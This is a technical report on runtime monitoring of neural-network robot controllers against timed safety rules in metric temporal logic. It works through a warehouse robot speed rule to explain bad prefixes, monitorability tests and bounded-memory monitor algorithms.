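# Runtime monitoring of learned controllers against timed safety specifications, and the memory it needs

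## What does a runtime monitor of a learned controller check?

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a system's behaviour as it happens and reports whether that behaviour satisfies or violates a specification. The field took its name, runtime verification, from a 2001 workshop, and some of the early work, at NASA's Ames Research Center, focused on software for spacecraft and rovers. This report covers robots, vehicles and drones with a learned controller, which is a control policy, usually a neural network, that is trained rather than programmed by hand and chooses actions from sensor data. The specifications are timed, meaning they specify what must happen and how soon. A common language for them is metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990 and which adds time intervals to operators that describe the order of events.

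A warehouse robot, for example, might have sensors that measure its speed and its distance to the nearest person fifty times a second, giving 1,440,000 samples in an eight-hour shift. Its safety rule is that whenever a person is within 1.5 m, the robot's speed must be below 0.3 m/s within half a second and then stay below it for at least two seconds. For as long as the robot works, a monitor must keep reporting whether the rule holds.

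### The control loop

A controlled robot runs in a loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, the controller computes a command from the measurements, the motors carry it out, and the world moves to a new state, which the sensors then measure. Control engineers call the physical part of the loop the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as two equations:

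u(k) = N(x(k−1))

x(k) = P(x(k−1), u(k))

Here x(k) is the state after k turns, u(k) is the command, N is the neural network and P is the plant. In the equations, the controller receives the true state, but a real robot has only measurements of it.

Newer robot policies use the same loop with larger components. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes software for running vision-language-action models, which are networks that take in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, and output a chunk of H actions. The robot executes the first S actions before it observes again, so the controller gets no new input while they run.

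The monitor runs alongside the control loop and reads a copy of the measurements, plus the commands if the rule mentions them. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) describes its task as passive observation of a running system. It can take a sample every 20 milliseconds, even while the controller is halfway through a chunk. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, so a controller with a billion weights is no harder to monitor than one with a hundred. For the warehouse rule, it needs two numbers per sample, distance and speed. Getting the distance is simple with a laser scanner, but if only cameras are available, the monitor must infer it from images. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting on a pedestrian crossing.

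### Why not prove the controller safe in advance?

An alternative to monitoring is to prove, before the robot enters the warehouse, that no possible run breaks the rule. This is hard in theory and still hard in practice when the control loop includes a neural network.

No algorithm can decide, for every loop of a neural network and a plant, whether the loop ever reaches a given target state. Schilling and Zimmermann show this with a two-counter machine, a simple program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it eventually stops. They build a network that takes in the current line number and the two counter values and outputs the next ones. The plant only feeds the output back as the new state, so asking whether the loop reaches the target state is the same as asking whether the program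 stops. A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is enough, with a single starting state. Even without a loop, deciding whether one pass through a network of ReLU units (units that output the larger of zero and their input) can land in a given region is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case.

The undecidability result does not rule out proofs about particular controllers over a limited time, and its construction needs counters that can grow without bound, which no physical robot has. Verification tools look for such proofs. Reachability analysis, one of the main methods, starts from a region of possible initial states and computes, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could then be in. If none of these regions touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because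 the computed regions are larger than the true ones and the excess can build up from step to step.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the central obstacle. They ran six tools, including their own, CLIPPER, on twelve instances from the 2025 round of a competition for such software. The instances have 2 to 12 state variables, run for 10 to 50 steps, and use controllers with at most about 500 neurons. CLIPPER certified six of the eight instances whose specification holds. No tool reached a verdict on the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking. In the instance most like the warehouse, a robot must reach a goal and avoid an obstacle over 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, using a controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The fastest tool took 265 seconds to certify these six seconds of motion for the ordinarily trained controller, and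 7.4 seconds for a second controller trained to withstand adversarial inputs.

Verification is harder when the controller works from camera images. On an emergency-braking benchmark with an image-based controller and only two state variables, earlier work had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells of the state space undecided, neither refuted by simulation nor covered by a proof. Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to those cells, and their image experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre GPU. Many of the strongest robot policies now use transformers and diffusion models. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that these are often opaque to current analysers, although there have been first attempts to analyse them.

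The difficulty of verification depends partly on the choice of controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells and can be represented exactly as Boolean circuits. This avoids much of the difficulty of bounding a network's activations over continuous regions, so closed-loop analysis scales far better. These controllers have also learned policies comparable to those of conventional networks on demanding control tasks. A team that can choose such a design may be able to prove a good deal beforehand, but a team given a large pretrained policy mostly cannot. The latter can simulate many runs, which scales well and is common in industry, but simulation gives no formal guarantee, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes.

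Runtime monitoring considers only the current behaviour of a system, whereas model checking, the classical form of verification, considers all behaviours of a model (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019, *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*). The monitor therefore needs no model of the plant and no bounds on the network, but its verdict covers only the current run. A shift in which nobody came within 1.5 m of the robot satisfies the rule but gives no evidence about whether the robot brakes for people. Detecting a violation also does not undo it. Manganaris and colleagues describe the usual response as halting the policy so that a person can step in, which helps with what happens next.

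### Traces and time

The monitor's input is a trace, the record of a run. Traces come in two forms, and the same formula can mean slightly different things on each.

A trace viewed as a sequence of events is a list of observations, each with a time-stamp and the set of basic statements true at that moment. Ho and colleagues call this a timed word. They require the time-stamps to start at zero, increase strictly and, in an infinite run, grow past every bound. The last condition excludes sequences such as 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which would fit infinitely many observations into two seconds.

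A trace treated as a signal assigns a set of true statements to every instant, including those between samples. It can change only finitely many times in any finite period. Sensors deliver only samples, so software has to rebuild the signal from them. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, use the simplest method, which holds each sampled value until the next sample arrives.

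Time can be discrete or dense. In discrete time, timestamps are whole numbers of some unit. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (Gunadi and Tiu, 2013), which describes monitors built for Android phones, uses whole-number timestamps, and several events may share one. Android's clock counts in milliseconds. In dense time, a timestamp can be any non-negative real number, so there is no smallest gap between two events. Discrete time suits the warehouse robot, which samples every 20 milliseconds, while dense time is a better fit for a sensor that reports only when something changes, since a change can happen at any moment.

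The difference between events and signals matters when a formula refers to a time between samples. Suppose a rule requires that a person be near exactly 0.03 seconds from now, and the robot takes samples at 0, 0.02, 0.04 seconds and so on. On the event reading, the requirement fails wherever the person stands, because no observation lies 0.03 seconds after any other. On the signal reading, the value sampled at 0.02 seconds still holds at 0.03, so it determines whether the requirement is met. The two readings agree on the warehouse rule if samples hold their value until the next one, because the rule's intervals, 0.5 and 2 seconds, are exact multiples of 0.02.

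### Metric temporal logic

An MTL formula is built from basic statements called propositions, such as p for "a person is within 1.5 m" and s for "speed is below 0.3 m/s". The constant *true* and every proposition are formulas. If φ and ψ are formulas, so are ¬φ (not φ), φ ∧ ψ (both), φ U[a,b] ψ (φ until ψ) and φ S[a,b] ψ (φ since ψ). The interval [a,b] may be open at either end or have no upper limit.

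A formula is true or false at a position in the trace. Write t(i) for the time-stamp of observation i. Then:

- p holds at i if observation i records p as true.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not hold at i.
- φ ∧ ψ holds at i if φ and ψ both hold at i.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds at i if there is a position j ≥ i such that t(j) − t(i) lies in [a,b], ψ holds at j, and φ holds at every k with i ≤ k < j.
- φ S[a,b] ψ holds at i if there is a position j ≤ i such that t(i) − t(j) lies in [a,b], ψ holds at j, and φ holds at every k with j < k ≤ i.

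For signals the same definitions apply with instants in place of positions.

"Until" concerns the future, and "since" concerns the past. For instance, the formula s S[0,5] p holds now if a person was near at some moment in the last five seconds and the robot has been slow at every sample after that moment.

The operators that people actually write are abbreviations:

| Operator | Read as | Definition |
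|---|---|---|
| F[a,b] φ | eventually, between a and b from now | true U[a,b] φ |
| G[a,b] φ | always, between a and b from now | ¬F[a,b] ¬φ |
| O[a,b] φ | once, between a and b ago | true S[a,b] φ |
| H[a,b] φ | historically, throughout a to b ago | ¬O[a,b] ¬φ |

"Always" is defined as "not eventually not", and "historically" is defined the same way for the past. An operator without an interval covers the present and all of the future, or the present and all of the past. The formula φ → ψ abbreviates ¬(φ ∧ ¬ψ), so it is false only where φ is true and ψ is false.

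Authors differ on whether the present moment counts. Ho and colleagues start from strict operators, for which j must lie strictly after i (or strictly before it, for "since"), and then define "weak" versions that include the present. Gunadi and Tiu include the present in their basic "since". The definitions above also include it, because a robot that is already moving slowly when a person approaches should satisfy the warehouse rule.

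### From measurements to propositions

Sensors do not deliver p and s. They deliver a distance d in metres and a speed v in metres per second. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, closes the gap by letting inequalities over real-valued signals serve as the basic statements. In the form that Deshmukh and colleagues use, each basic statement reads f(x) > 0, where x is the vector of measurements and f is a function that turns it into one number. For the robot:

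p is 1.5 − d > 0

s is 0.3 − v > 0

With a person 1.2 m away and the robot moving at 0.8 m/s, the first expression is 0.3, so p is true, and the second is −0.5, so s is false. The rest of the logic works as in MTL. At time t, G[a,b] φ requires φ to hold throughout the interval from t+a to t+b, and F[a,b] φ requires it to hold at some point in that interval. A monitor that uses only true and false discards the sizes of values like 0.3 and −0.5, but one that keeps them can compute robustness, which is how much a run satisfies or violates a formula.

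### The robot rule, worked by hand

In symbols the rule is

G(p → F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s)

The innermost part, G[0,2] s, holds at a given moment if the robot is slow then and stays slow for the next two seconds. F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s holds if G[0,2] s is true at some moment within the next half second. The arrow means that this must hold whenever a person is near, and the outer G applies the requirement to every sample of the run.

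Take two runs of four seconds each. In both, a person is near from 1.00 to 1.40 s, and the robot travels at 0.8 m/s until it brakes, dropping below 0.3 m/s at 1.30 s. In one run the last slow sample is at 3.48 s, and in the other it is at 3.34 s. After that the robot is fast until the end. Working upwards from the smallest subformula gives the samples at which each part is true, in seconds:

| Formula | Compliant run | Violating run |
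|---|---|---|
| p | 1.00 to 1.40 | 1.00 to 1.40 |
| s | 1.30 to 3.48 | 1.30 to 3.34 |
| G[0,2] s | 1.30 to 1.48 | 1.30 to 1.34 |
| F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s | 0.80 to 1.48 | 0.80 to 1.34 |
| p → F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s | every sample | every sample except 1.36, 1.38 and 1.40 |
| The whole rule, at time 0 | true | false |

In the compliant run, the robot first becomes slow at 1.30 s and stays slow up to 3.48 s, so in the third row a two-second slow stretch can begin only between 1.30 s and 1.48 s. The fourth row starts half a second earlier, at 0.80 s, because 1.30 s is just within range from there. Every sample with a person near lies between 0.80 s and 1.48 s, so the rule holds.

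The run violates the specification even though the robot slowed down 0.3 seconds after the person appeared and stayed slow for just over two seconds. The requirement applies separately to each sample with a person near. For the sample at 1.36 s, the slow stretch must begin between 1.36 and 1.86 s, and every two-second stretch beginning then includes the fast sample at 3.36 s. More generally, one fast sample is enough for a violation if a person was near between half a second and two seconds before it. The violation is certain from 3.36 s onwards, whatever the robot does afterwards, and the run up to that point is called a bad prefix.

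Whoever wrote the rule may have wanted only one slow stretch per arrival. The rule then needs a condition that is true only when a person has just come near, such as p ∧ O[0.02,0.02] ¬p, "a person is near, and one sample ago nobody was". If this condition replaces p, the rule applies only at 1.00 s, and the second run complies. An English version of the rule can easily leave open which meaning is intended, but the formula has to specify one, and the monitor will enforce that one.

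### The cost of storing everything

A naive monitor based on the table would store p and s for every sample, then evaluate the subformulas from the simplest up. Each sample takes 2 bits, so a shift of 1,440,000 samples takes 2,880,000 bits, or 360 kB. Storing the distance and speed as 64-bit numbers instead would take about 23 MB.

A laptop can easily store 360 kB, but many small microcontrollers have less working memory than that. The bigger problem is that the record grows by 45 kB an hour for as long as the robot runs, so a robot that works around the clock would accumulate nearly 400 MB in a year. Processing time would also grow if the monitor reread the whole record at every sample. By the end of one shift, it would have read about a trillion entries, and at the last sample it would have 20 milliseconds to read all 1,440,000 entries in the record.

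Bauer and colleagues distinguish recording the whole behaviour and checking it later from processing events as they arrive, and point out that only the second can detect a violation when it occurs. But a monitor that processes events as they arrive can still store all of them. Deshmukh and colleagues call storing the entire trace impractical on a deployed system, because embedded software usually has few resources to spare. Gunadi and Tiu encountered the same problem on phones, where Android can generate thousands of events an hour and a monitor that had to keep them all would slow down markedly over time.

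Ideally, a monitor's memory does not depend on how long the run has lasted, a property called trace-length independence. A fixed amount of memory, set before the robot starts, must be enough whether the run lasts an hour or a year. By definition, this amount may depend on the formula and on how many samples arrive per second. Bauer and colleagues, and later Ho and colleagues, also require the monitor's running time to be independent of trace length. The warehouse rule looks like a good candidate because a sample cannot affect any verdict still open more than 2.5 seconds later, so the monitor no longer needs older samples.

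## How can a monitor judge a run that has not ended?

The warehouse rule starts with "always", so it covers every sample the robot will ever take, but at any moment the monitor has read only finitely many of them. The monitor can still give a final verdict if the samples so far leave only one outcome possible. A finite run is a bad prefix if every infinite continuation of it violates the specification, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies the specification. After any other finite run, the verdict stays open and the monitor keeps reading. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls both kinds of prefix "definitive" because no later observation can overturn the verdict.

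### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Every run that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. "The speed never exceeds 2 m/s" is a safety property, since a run has violated it as soon as one sample is above 2 m/s. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. "The robot eventually returns to its dock" is a liveness property, because a robot that has stayed away for a week could still come back. Many specifications mix the two. Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Amjad and colleagues give a new, computer-checked proof. In their construction, every bad prefix of the original property is also a bad prefix of the safety property, so only the safety property can trigger a monitor's alarms.

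The docking property has good prefixes, which end when the robot docks. The property "every request is eventually granted", or G(r → F g), has neither good nor bad prefixes. Any finite run can be continued with only grants, which satisfies the specification, or with only ungranted requests, which violates it, so a monitor can never reach a verdict. The same is true of the rule "whenever a person is near, the robot eventually slows down".

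Adding a deadline to the rule lets a monitor detect violations. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the original rule with a version in which the grant must come within 5 time units. Once more than 5 units have passed since a request without a grant, the violation is certain, so the new rule is a safety property. This depends on time-stamps growing past every bound, because otherwise a run might never reach the deadline. Even with the deadline, a monitor cannot confirm that an unfinished run satisfies the rule, because a later request could still go unanswered.

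### Counting negations

Amara and colleagues call a monitor sound if it reports a violation only on a bad prefix and satisfaction only on a good one. A monitor is violation complete if it reports a violation, after finitely many events, on every run that violates the formula. A formula is violation-monitorable if some monitor is both sound and violation complete for it, so every violation-monitorable formula expresses a safety property. A formula is satisfaction-monitorable if some sound monitor reports satisfaction on every run that satisfies the formula.

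No algorithm can decide, for every MTL formula, whether any run satisfies it, which rules out many tests based on what formulas mean. The test that Amara and colleagues propose looks only at how someone has written the formula:

1. Expand the abbreviations until only ¬, ∧ and U remain.
2. Set aside every "until" whose interval has an upper limit. Also set aside those with *false* on the left. (In this version of the logic "until" skips the present, so *false* U ψ means that ψ holds at the very next event.)
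3. For each remaining "until", which they call unconstrained, count the negations it stands under.

The formula is violation-monitorable if all the counts are odd, satisfaction-monitorable if all are even, and both if no unconstrained "until" remains.

The count works because an "until" with no upper limit requires something to happen eventually, which the finite part of a run seen so far can confirm but never refute. A negation swaps confirming and refuting, and a second negation swaps them back. An "until" with an upper limit can be either confirmed or refuted, because the answer is known once the limit passes. A requirement on the next event can also be settled, because the full runs are infinite and so the next event always arrives.

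Written out in full, the robot rule is

¬(true U (p ∧ ¬(true U[0,0.5] ¬(true U[0,2] ¬s))))

The two inner "untils" have upper limits of 0.5 and 2 seconds, so they don't affect the test. The outer "until" has no upper limit and is under one negation, which is an odd number, so the rule is violation-monitorable. The rule needs two changes to fit the paper's version of MTL. Interval limits must be whole numbers, so time is counted in half-seconds, which turns 0.5 and 2 into 1 and 4. Each event must also have exactly one action, so the four combinations of p and s become four actions.

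| Formula | Negations above each unconstrained "until" | What some sound monitor can report |
|---|---|---|
| F d, "the robot eventually docks" | 0 | every satisfaction |
| G(r → F g) | 1 and 2 | the test gives no guarantee |
| G(r → F[0,5] g) | 1 | every violation |
| G(p → F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s) | 1 | every violation |
| p → F[0,0.5] G[0,2] s, at a single sample | none left | every violation and every satisfaction |

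The last two rows suggest how a monitor for the robot rule can work. Each sample with a person near starts a separate check, which always ends in a yes or a no. The monitor can raise an alarm after a single no, but a yes settles only that check. Amara and colleagues also provide a compiler that builds such monitors from formulas. A rule that is monitorable in this sense may still need a lot of memory, and they note that a rule with a deadline can need an unbounded amount unless something limits how densely events arrive.

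The test works the same way at any depth of nesting, which is useful for long specifications. But it is only a sufficient condition, because a formula that fails it may still be equivalent to one that passes.

### Monitorability without a guarantee

Other researchers use weaker definitions of "monitorable". Grosen and colleagues, in *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), require only that every finite run can be extended to a good or bad prefix, so that a verdict always remains possible. Amjad and colleagues study the untimed form of this definition and a still weaker one, which requires only that at least one good or bad prefix exists.

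The difference matters for a rule such as "whenever the robot leaves its dock, it must scan a shelf 2 to 5 minutes later, and at some time after that scan it must leave the dock again." A verdict is always possible, because the robot could leave the dock and then scan nothing for ten minutes, which would violate the rule. The rule is therefore monitorable in the sense that Grosen and colleagues use. But if the robot leaves the dock once, scans a shelf three minutes later, and then only scans shelves forever, it breaks the rule without any finite part of the run being a bad prefix, since it could still have left the dock again. Amara and colleagues use a formula of this form to argue for their stricter definition. A monitor would raise no alarm for infinitely many violating runs and give no confirmation for infinitely many satisfying ones.

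The stricter definition is better for a safety monitor because a warehouse operator needs to know that violations will set off an alarm, not just that an alarm is possible on some other run. The weaker definition is still useful for finding specifications that are not worth monitoring at all.

Grosen and colleagues also studied whether an algorithm can decide monitorability. They worked with timed automata, finite-state machines with clocks that can be reset and compared with constants. The sets of runs that these machines accept are the timed regular languages. They found an algorithm for deterministic timed Muller automata, a less expressive class in which each input leads to only one sequence of states. Their approach does not work for non-deterministic automata because it relies on a perfect verdict, one given at the shortest good or bad prefix. Before the first event, a perfect monitor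 would have to report satisfaction exactly when every possible run satisfies the specification. No algorithm can decide whether this is the case for non-deterministic timed automata or for MTL. Amara and colleagues avoid the problem by letting a sound monitor give its verdict late.

### Informative prefixes

A monitor also cannot always derive the perfect verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues give the example "eventually a, or eventually not a", which is true before the monitor has read anything, although the verdict on each half is still open. "Eventually b, or eventually not c" also has two open halves, but the verdict on the whole is open too.

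Ho and colleagues settle for two main ways of evaluating a formula on a finite run, both of which a monitor can compute part by part. Strong satisfaction treats whatever lies beyond the last observation as unfavourable, and weak satisfaction treats it as favourable. The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds strongly only if the run already contains the moment at which ψ holds. It can hold weakly without that moment if φ has held so far and less than b has passed. So no finite run strongly satisfies "always slow", while every run shorter than 5 seconds weakly satisfies "slow at some time in the next 5 seconds". Negation exchanges the two, so a run strongly satisfies ¬φ exactly when it does not weakly satisfy φ.

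An informative bad prefix is a finite run that does not even weakly satisfy the formula, and an informative good prefix is one that strongly satisfies it. Every informative bad prefix is a bad prefix, but some bad prefixes are not informative. Ho and colleagues show this with a pair of equivalent formulas. Let h mean "the horn sounds", and let the operators skip the present moment, as theirs do:

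A: F G ¬h ∧ G(h → F(0,3) h)

B: G ¬h ∧ G(h → F(0,3) h)

Formula A requires that the horn eventually fall silent for good and that each sounding be followed by another in less than three seconds. If the horn sounds once after time 0, it has to keep sounding forever, which contradicts the first requirement. A therefore allows no sounding after time 0, and formula B expresses this restriction directly. Suppose that the horn sounds at 0 and 2 seconds and that the next observation, at 5.5 seconds, finds it silent. The run up to 2 seconds is a bad prefix for both formulas. It is informative for B, so a monitor can report the violation at 2 seconds. For A, the monitor has to wait until the observation at 5.5 seconds shows that the three-second limit has passed.

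A monitor can also miss a violation of A entirely. If the horn sounds every two seconds forever, the run violates A, but none of its prefixes is informative for A, so the monitor never reports the violation. A also fails the negation test, because its first half has one unconstrained "until" under no negation and another under one negation, while B passes. Specification writers should therefore look for the form that states the prohibition directly.

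The robot rule has no such hidden violations, because staying slow from now on is the best continuation for every sample at once. A finite run therefore becomes bad only when the two seconds of slow motion required for some particular sample with a person near are no longer possible, and weak satisfaction fails at the same moment.

The time a monitor needs to detect a violation varies. Suppose that a person is near at time t. The robot must begin a two-second slow stretch between t and t + 0.5, so no verdict is certain before t + 0.5. If the robot is fast at t + 0.5, the monitor can raise an alarm at once, because every permitted stretch includes that sample. If the robot slows down just in time but speeds up at t + 2.5, a moment too early, the violation shows only then, which is the longest it can take. These 2.5 seconds are the formula's horizon, which is how far beyond a moment a monitor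 may have to look to decide the formula at that moment. Ho and colleagues calculate the horizon by adding the upper limits of nested future operators, here 0.5 and 2.

### Looking back instead of ahead

Another design avoids the future altogether. It waits for the whole horizon to pass and then looks back. Shifted by 2.5 seconds and written with the past operators "once" (O) and "historically" (H), the robot rule becomes

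G(O[2.5,2.5] p → O[0,0.5] H[0,2] s)

If a person was near exactly 2.5 seconds ago, then a two-second slow stretch must have ended at some moment in the last half second. Such a stretch began between 2.5 and 2 seconds ago, which is the half second that the original rule allows. The monitor evaluates the part inside the brackets at every sample and raises the alarm at the first "false".

Ulus (2026), in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*, argues that online monitors should use only past operators, for two reasons. First, a monitor for future operators has to track the different ways the run might continue, and in the worst case this bookkeeping is exponential unless the monitor delays its output. Second, a delayed output has little practical value, because a supervisory controller needs an answer about the present and may be unable to act on one that arrives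 later. With past operators, the truth of a formula at each sample depends only on what the monitor has already read, so the monitor can give a definite output immediately.

The rewritten robot rule gives an output immediately at each sample, but that output concerns a person who was nearby 2.5 seconds earlier, so the rewriting has moved the delay from the output into the formula. A monitor that reports bad prefixes can detect the violation much sooner. If a person is near from 1.00 to 1.40 s and the robot never brakes from 0.8 m/s, that monitor can raise an alarm at 1.50 s, whereas the rewritten rule raises one at 3.50 s. In those two seconds the robot travels 1.6 m, which is more than the distance at which the rule begins to apply. By 1.50 s the violation is already unavoidable, and an earlier alarm would require a forecast.

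The rewritten rule also depends on regular sampling, because it contains a punctual constraint, a requirement about one exact delay. At 50 Hz there is always a sample exactly 2.5 seconds, or 125 samples, after any other, and the monitor must remember p for that long. If the sensor reported at irregular times, there might be no observation exactly 2.5 seconds after a sample in which a person was near, and on the event reading the monitor would never check that earlier sample.

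The argument about computational resources is weaker for the robot rule than it is in general. Ho and colleagues describe a monitor that handles past and future operators, nested in any way, in bounded memory if there is a fixed limit on the number of events in any unit of time. Its average running time per event grows in proportion to the size of the formula. The monitor needs automata for the outer, untimed part of the specification, and their size can be doubly exponential in the size of that part. But the outer part of the robot rule is only "always", which needs two states, one for no violation so far and one for violation. The theorem behind the monitor guarantees an alarm at some point after an informative bad prefix, but doesn't bound the delay. Their faster version fills in the value of a subformula as soon as the observations determine it. On the run without braking, the fast sample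 at 1.50 s shows that no two-second slow stretch began between 1.00 and 1.50 s, so the alarm can follow immediately.

Past-only monitoring works better if someone writes the rule for it from the start. As the earlier worked example showed, a single fast sample can be enough for a violation, and the past rule G(O[0.5,2] p → s) forbids such samples. A monitor can check this rule without waiting, and any alarm it raises is a violation of the original rule. But the past rule is weaker than the original, so it misses some violations. Suppose a person is near only at the 1.00 s sample, and the robot is slow only from 1.22 to 3.08 s. The slow stretch is too short for the original rule, but the monitor raises no alarm because the past rule only requires the robot to be slow from 1.50 to 3.00 s.

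The table gives the time of the first alarm on this run, on the run without braking, and on the violating run from the earlier worked example, in which the robot sped up after 3.34 s.

| Run | Bad-prefix monitor | Rewritten rule | Short past rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never brakes | 1.50 s | 3.50 s | 1.50 s |
| Robot speeds up after 3.34 s | 3.36 s | 3.86 s | 3.36 s |
| Person near at one sample only | 3.10 s | 3.50 s | no alarm |

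If the person in the last run had stayed near for another tenth of a second, the short rule would have raised its alarm at 3.10 s too. A team committed to past operators could run both past rules, the short one for prompt alarms and the rewritten one to catch the violations that the short one misses. A bad-prefix monitor does both from the original formula, so nobody has to work out by hand which violations a shorter rule would miss.

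## How does a monitor work in fixed memory when time comes in steps?

A monitor can evaluate past operators without future samples, but this alone does not keep its memory small. The formula O p, "a person has been near at some point", refers to the entire run so far. A monitor can check it with a single bit, which switches on at the first sample with a person near and then stays on. Discrete-time monitors handle every past operator in a similar way, discarding the samples and keeping a short summary that they update at each step.

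### One bit per operator

Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, showed in 2002 how to generate such a monitor automatically from any past formula without time bounds. The value of a past operator follows from the current sample and the operator's own value one sample earlier:

- O φ holds now if φ holds now or O φ held one sample ago.
- H φ holds now if φ holds now and H φ held one sample ago.
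- φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held one sample ago.

At the first sample there is no earlier value, so O φ and H φ equal φ, and φ S ψ equals ψ.

Take s S p, "the robot has been slow at every sample since a person was last near", on a run of eight samples, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
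| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s S p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At sample 1 the formula becomes true although the robot is fast, because "since" requires s only after the moment p holds. The slow samples 2 to 4 keep it true. At sample 6 the robot is fast and nobody is near, so the bit drops to 0. The robot is slow again at sample 7, but the bit stays 0 until another person comes near.

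The generator numbers the subformulas and writes a program that evaluates each one after its parts. The program stores the current and previous values in two arrays of bits. At each step, it fills in the current array, reports a violation if the bit for the whole formula is 0, and copies the current array over the previous one. Havelund and Roşu work through a formula with nine subformulas, which takes 18 bits. They observe that the next step reads only one old value per temporal operator, so only three bits need to be carried over. The time per sample is proportional to the size of the formula and does not depend on the length of the run.

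The operator "previously" looks back exactly one sample, so it needs a convention for the first sample of a run. Havelund and Roşu assume that whatever holds at the first sample also held before it, because a monitor may start at any point in the system's operation. If someone switches the warehouse robot on while standing next to it, the condition "a person is near, and previously nobody was" is therefore false at the first sample, and the monitor doesn't count an arrival.

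### Adding a time bound

The timed formula s S[2,3] p, with time counted in samples, requires that a person was near two or three samples ago and that the robot has been slow at every sample since. One bit is no longer enough, because the monitor must store how long ago the person was near. At samples 2 and 3 in the table, the monitor reads the same input and holds the same previous value of s S p, but the timed formula is false at sample 2 and true at sample 3.

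The obvious solution is to keep a window of past values that reaches back as far as the time bound. In hardware, a shift register does this with a row of one-bit cells. At each sample, every bit moves along one cell, the newest value enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer (2013), in *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems*, calculate the size of the circuit for φ S[a,b] ψ. It needs b cells for ψ and b − 1 for φ, so an interval of [5,1500] requires 2,999 cells, as well as 4,490 logic gates. The memory is fixed for a given formula, but it is proportional to the largest delay in that formula. The result must also pass through a chain of gates that gets longer as b grows, which limits how fast the circuit can run.

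### Shifting the interval

Thati and Roşu (2003), in *Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the recursion for "since" and let the interval change from one step to the next. If a person was near two or three samples ago, then from the point of view of the previous sample this was one or two samples ago. In general, let I be the interval and δ the time since the previous observation. Then φ S_I ψ holds now in either of two cases:

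- I contains 0 and ψ holds now.
- φ holds now, and φ S_(I−δ) ψ held at the previous observation.

Here I−δ is the interval moved δ units towards zero, with any part below zero cut off.

The monitor therefore needs the value of every version of the formula that shifting can produce. From [2,3] it gets [1,2], [0,1] and [0,0]. One more shift leaves an empty interval, for which the formula is always false. An operator with upper limit b has b + 1 versions, and each takes one bit. On the same eight samples the four bits are:

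| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s S[0,0] p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s S[0,1] p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s S[1,2] p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s S[2,3] p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each 1 moves down a row with every slow sample, so the person near at sample 1 produces a 1 in the bottom row at samples 3 and 4. The 1 for the person near at sample 5 never reaches the bottom row, because the fast sample 6 clears the column.

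When observations are evenly spaced, this is close to a shift register, but it also handles gaps. Suppose sample 3 is lost. At sample 4, two units have passed since the last observation, so the monitor shifts the interval by 2 and looks up s S[0,1] p at sample 2. That bit is 1 and the robot is slow at sample 4, so the formula is true at sample 4, as it was when sample 3 was present.

Thati and Roşu show that the number of versions is at most the size of the formula plus the sum of the constants in its intervals. For past formulas, both the memory and the time per observation are proportional to this number. Nested operators add to the total without multiplying it. But the constants depend on the unit of time. The robot rule has delays of 2.5, 2 and 0.5 seconds. At 50 Hz these are 125, 100 and 25 samples, which gives 126 + 101 + 26 = 253 versions. If the time-stamps counted milliseconds, the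 same rule would have 5,003. In dense time, δ could be any real number, so no finite list could include every version.

### Marking the future

Ulus turns the calculation around. When ψ holds at sample k, the monitor already knows that O[a,b] ψ will hold at every sample from k + a to k + b. It can mark those samples in advance and check, as each one arrives, whether it has a mark. For each timed operator the monitor stores a set V of marked samples, which it updates at each step. For O[a,b] ψ, the update and the output are:

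V(k) = V(k−1) ∪ [k+a, k+b] if ψ holds at k, and V(k) = V(k−1) otherwise

O[a,b] ψ holds at k exactly when k ∈ V(k)

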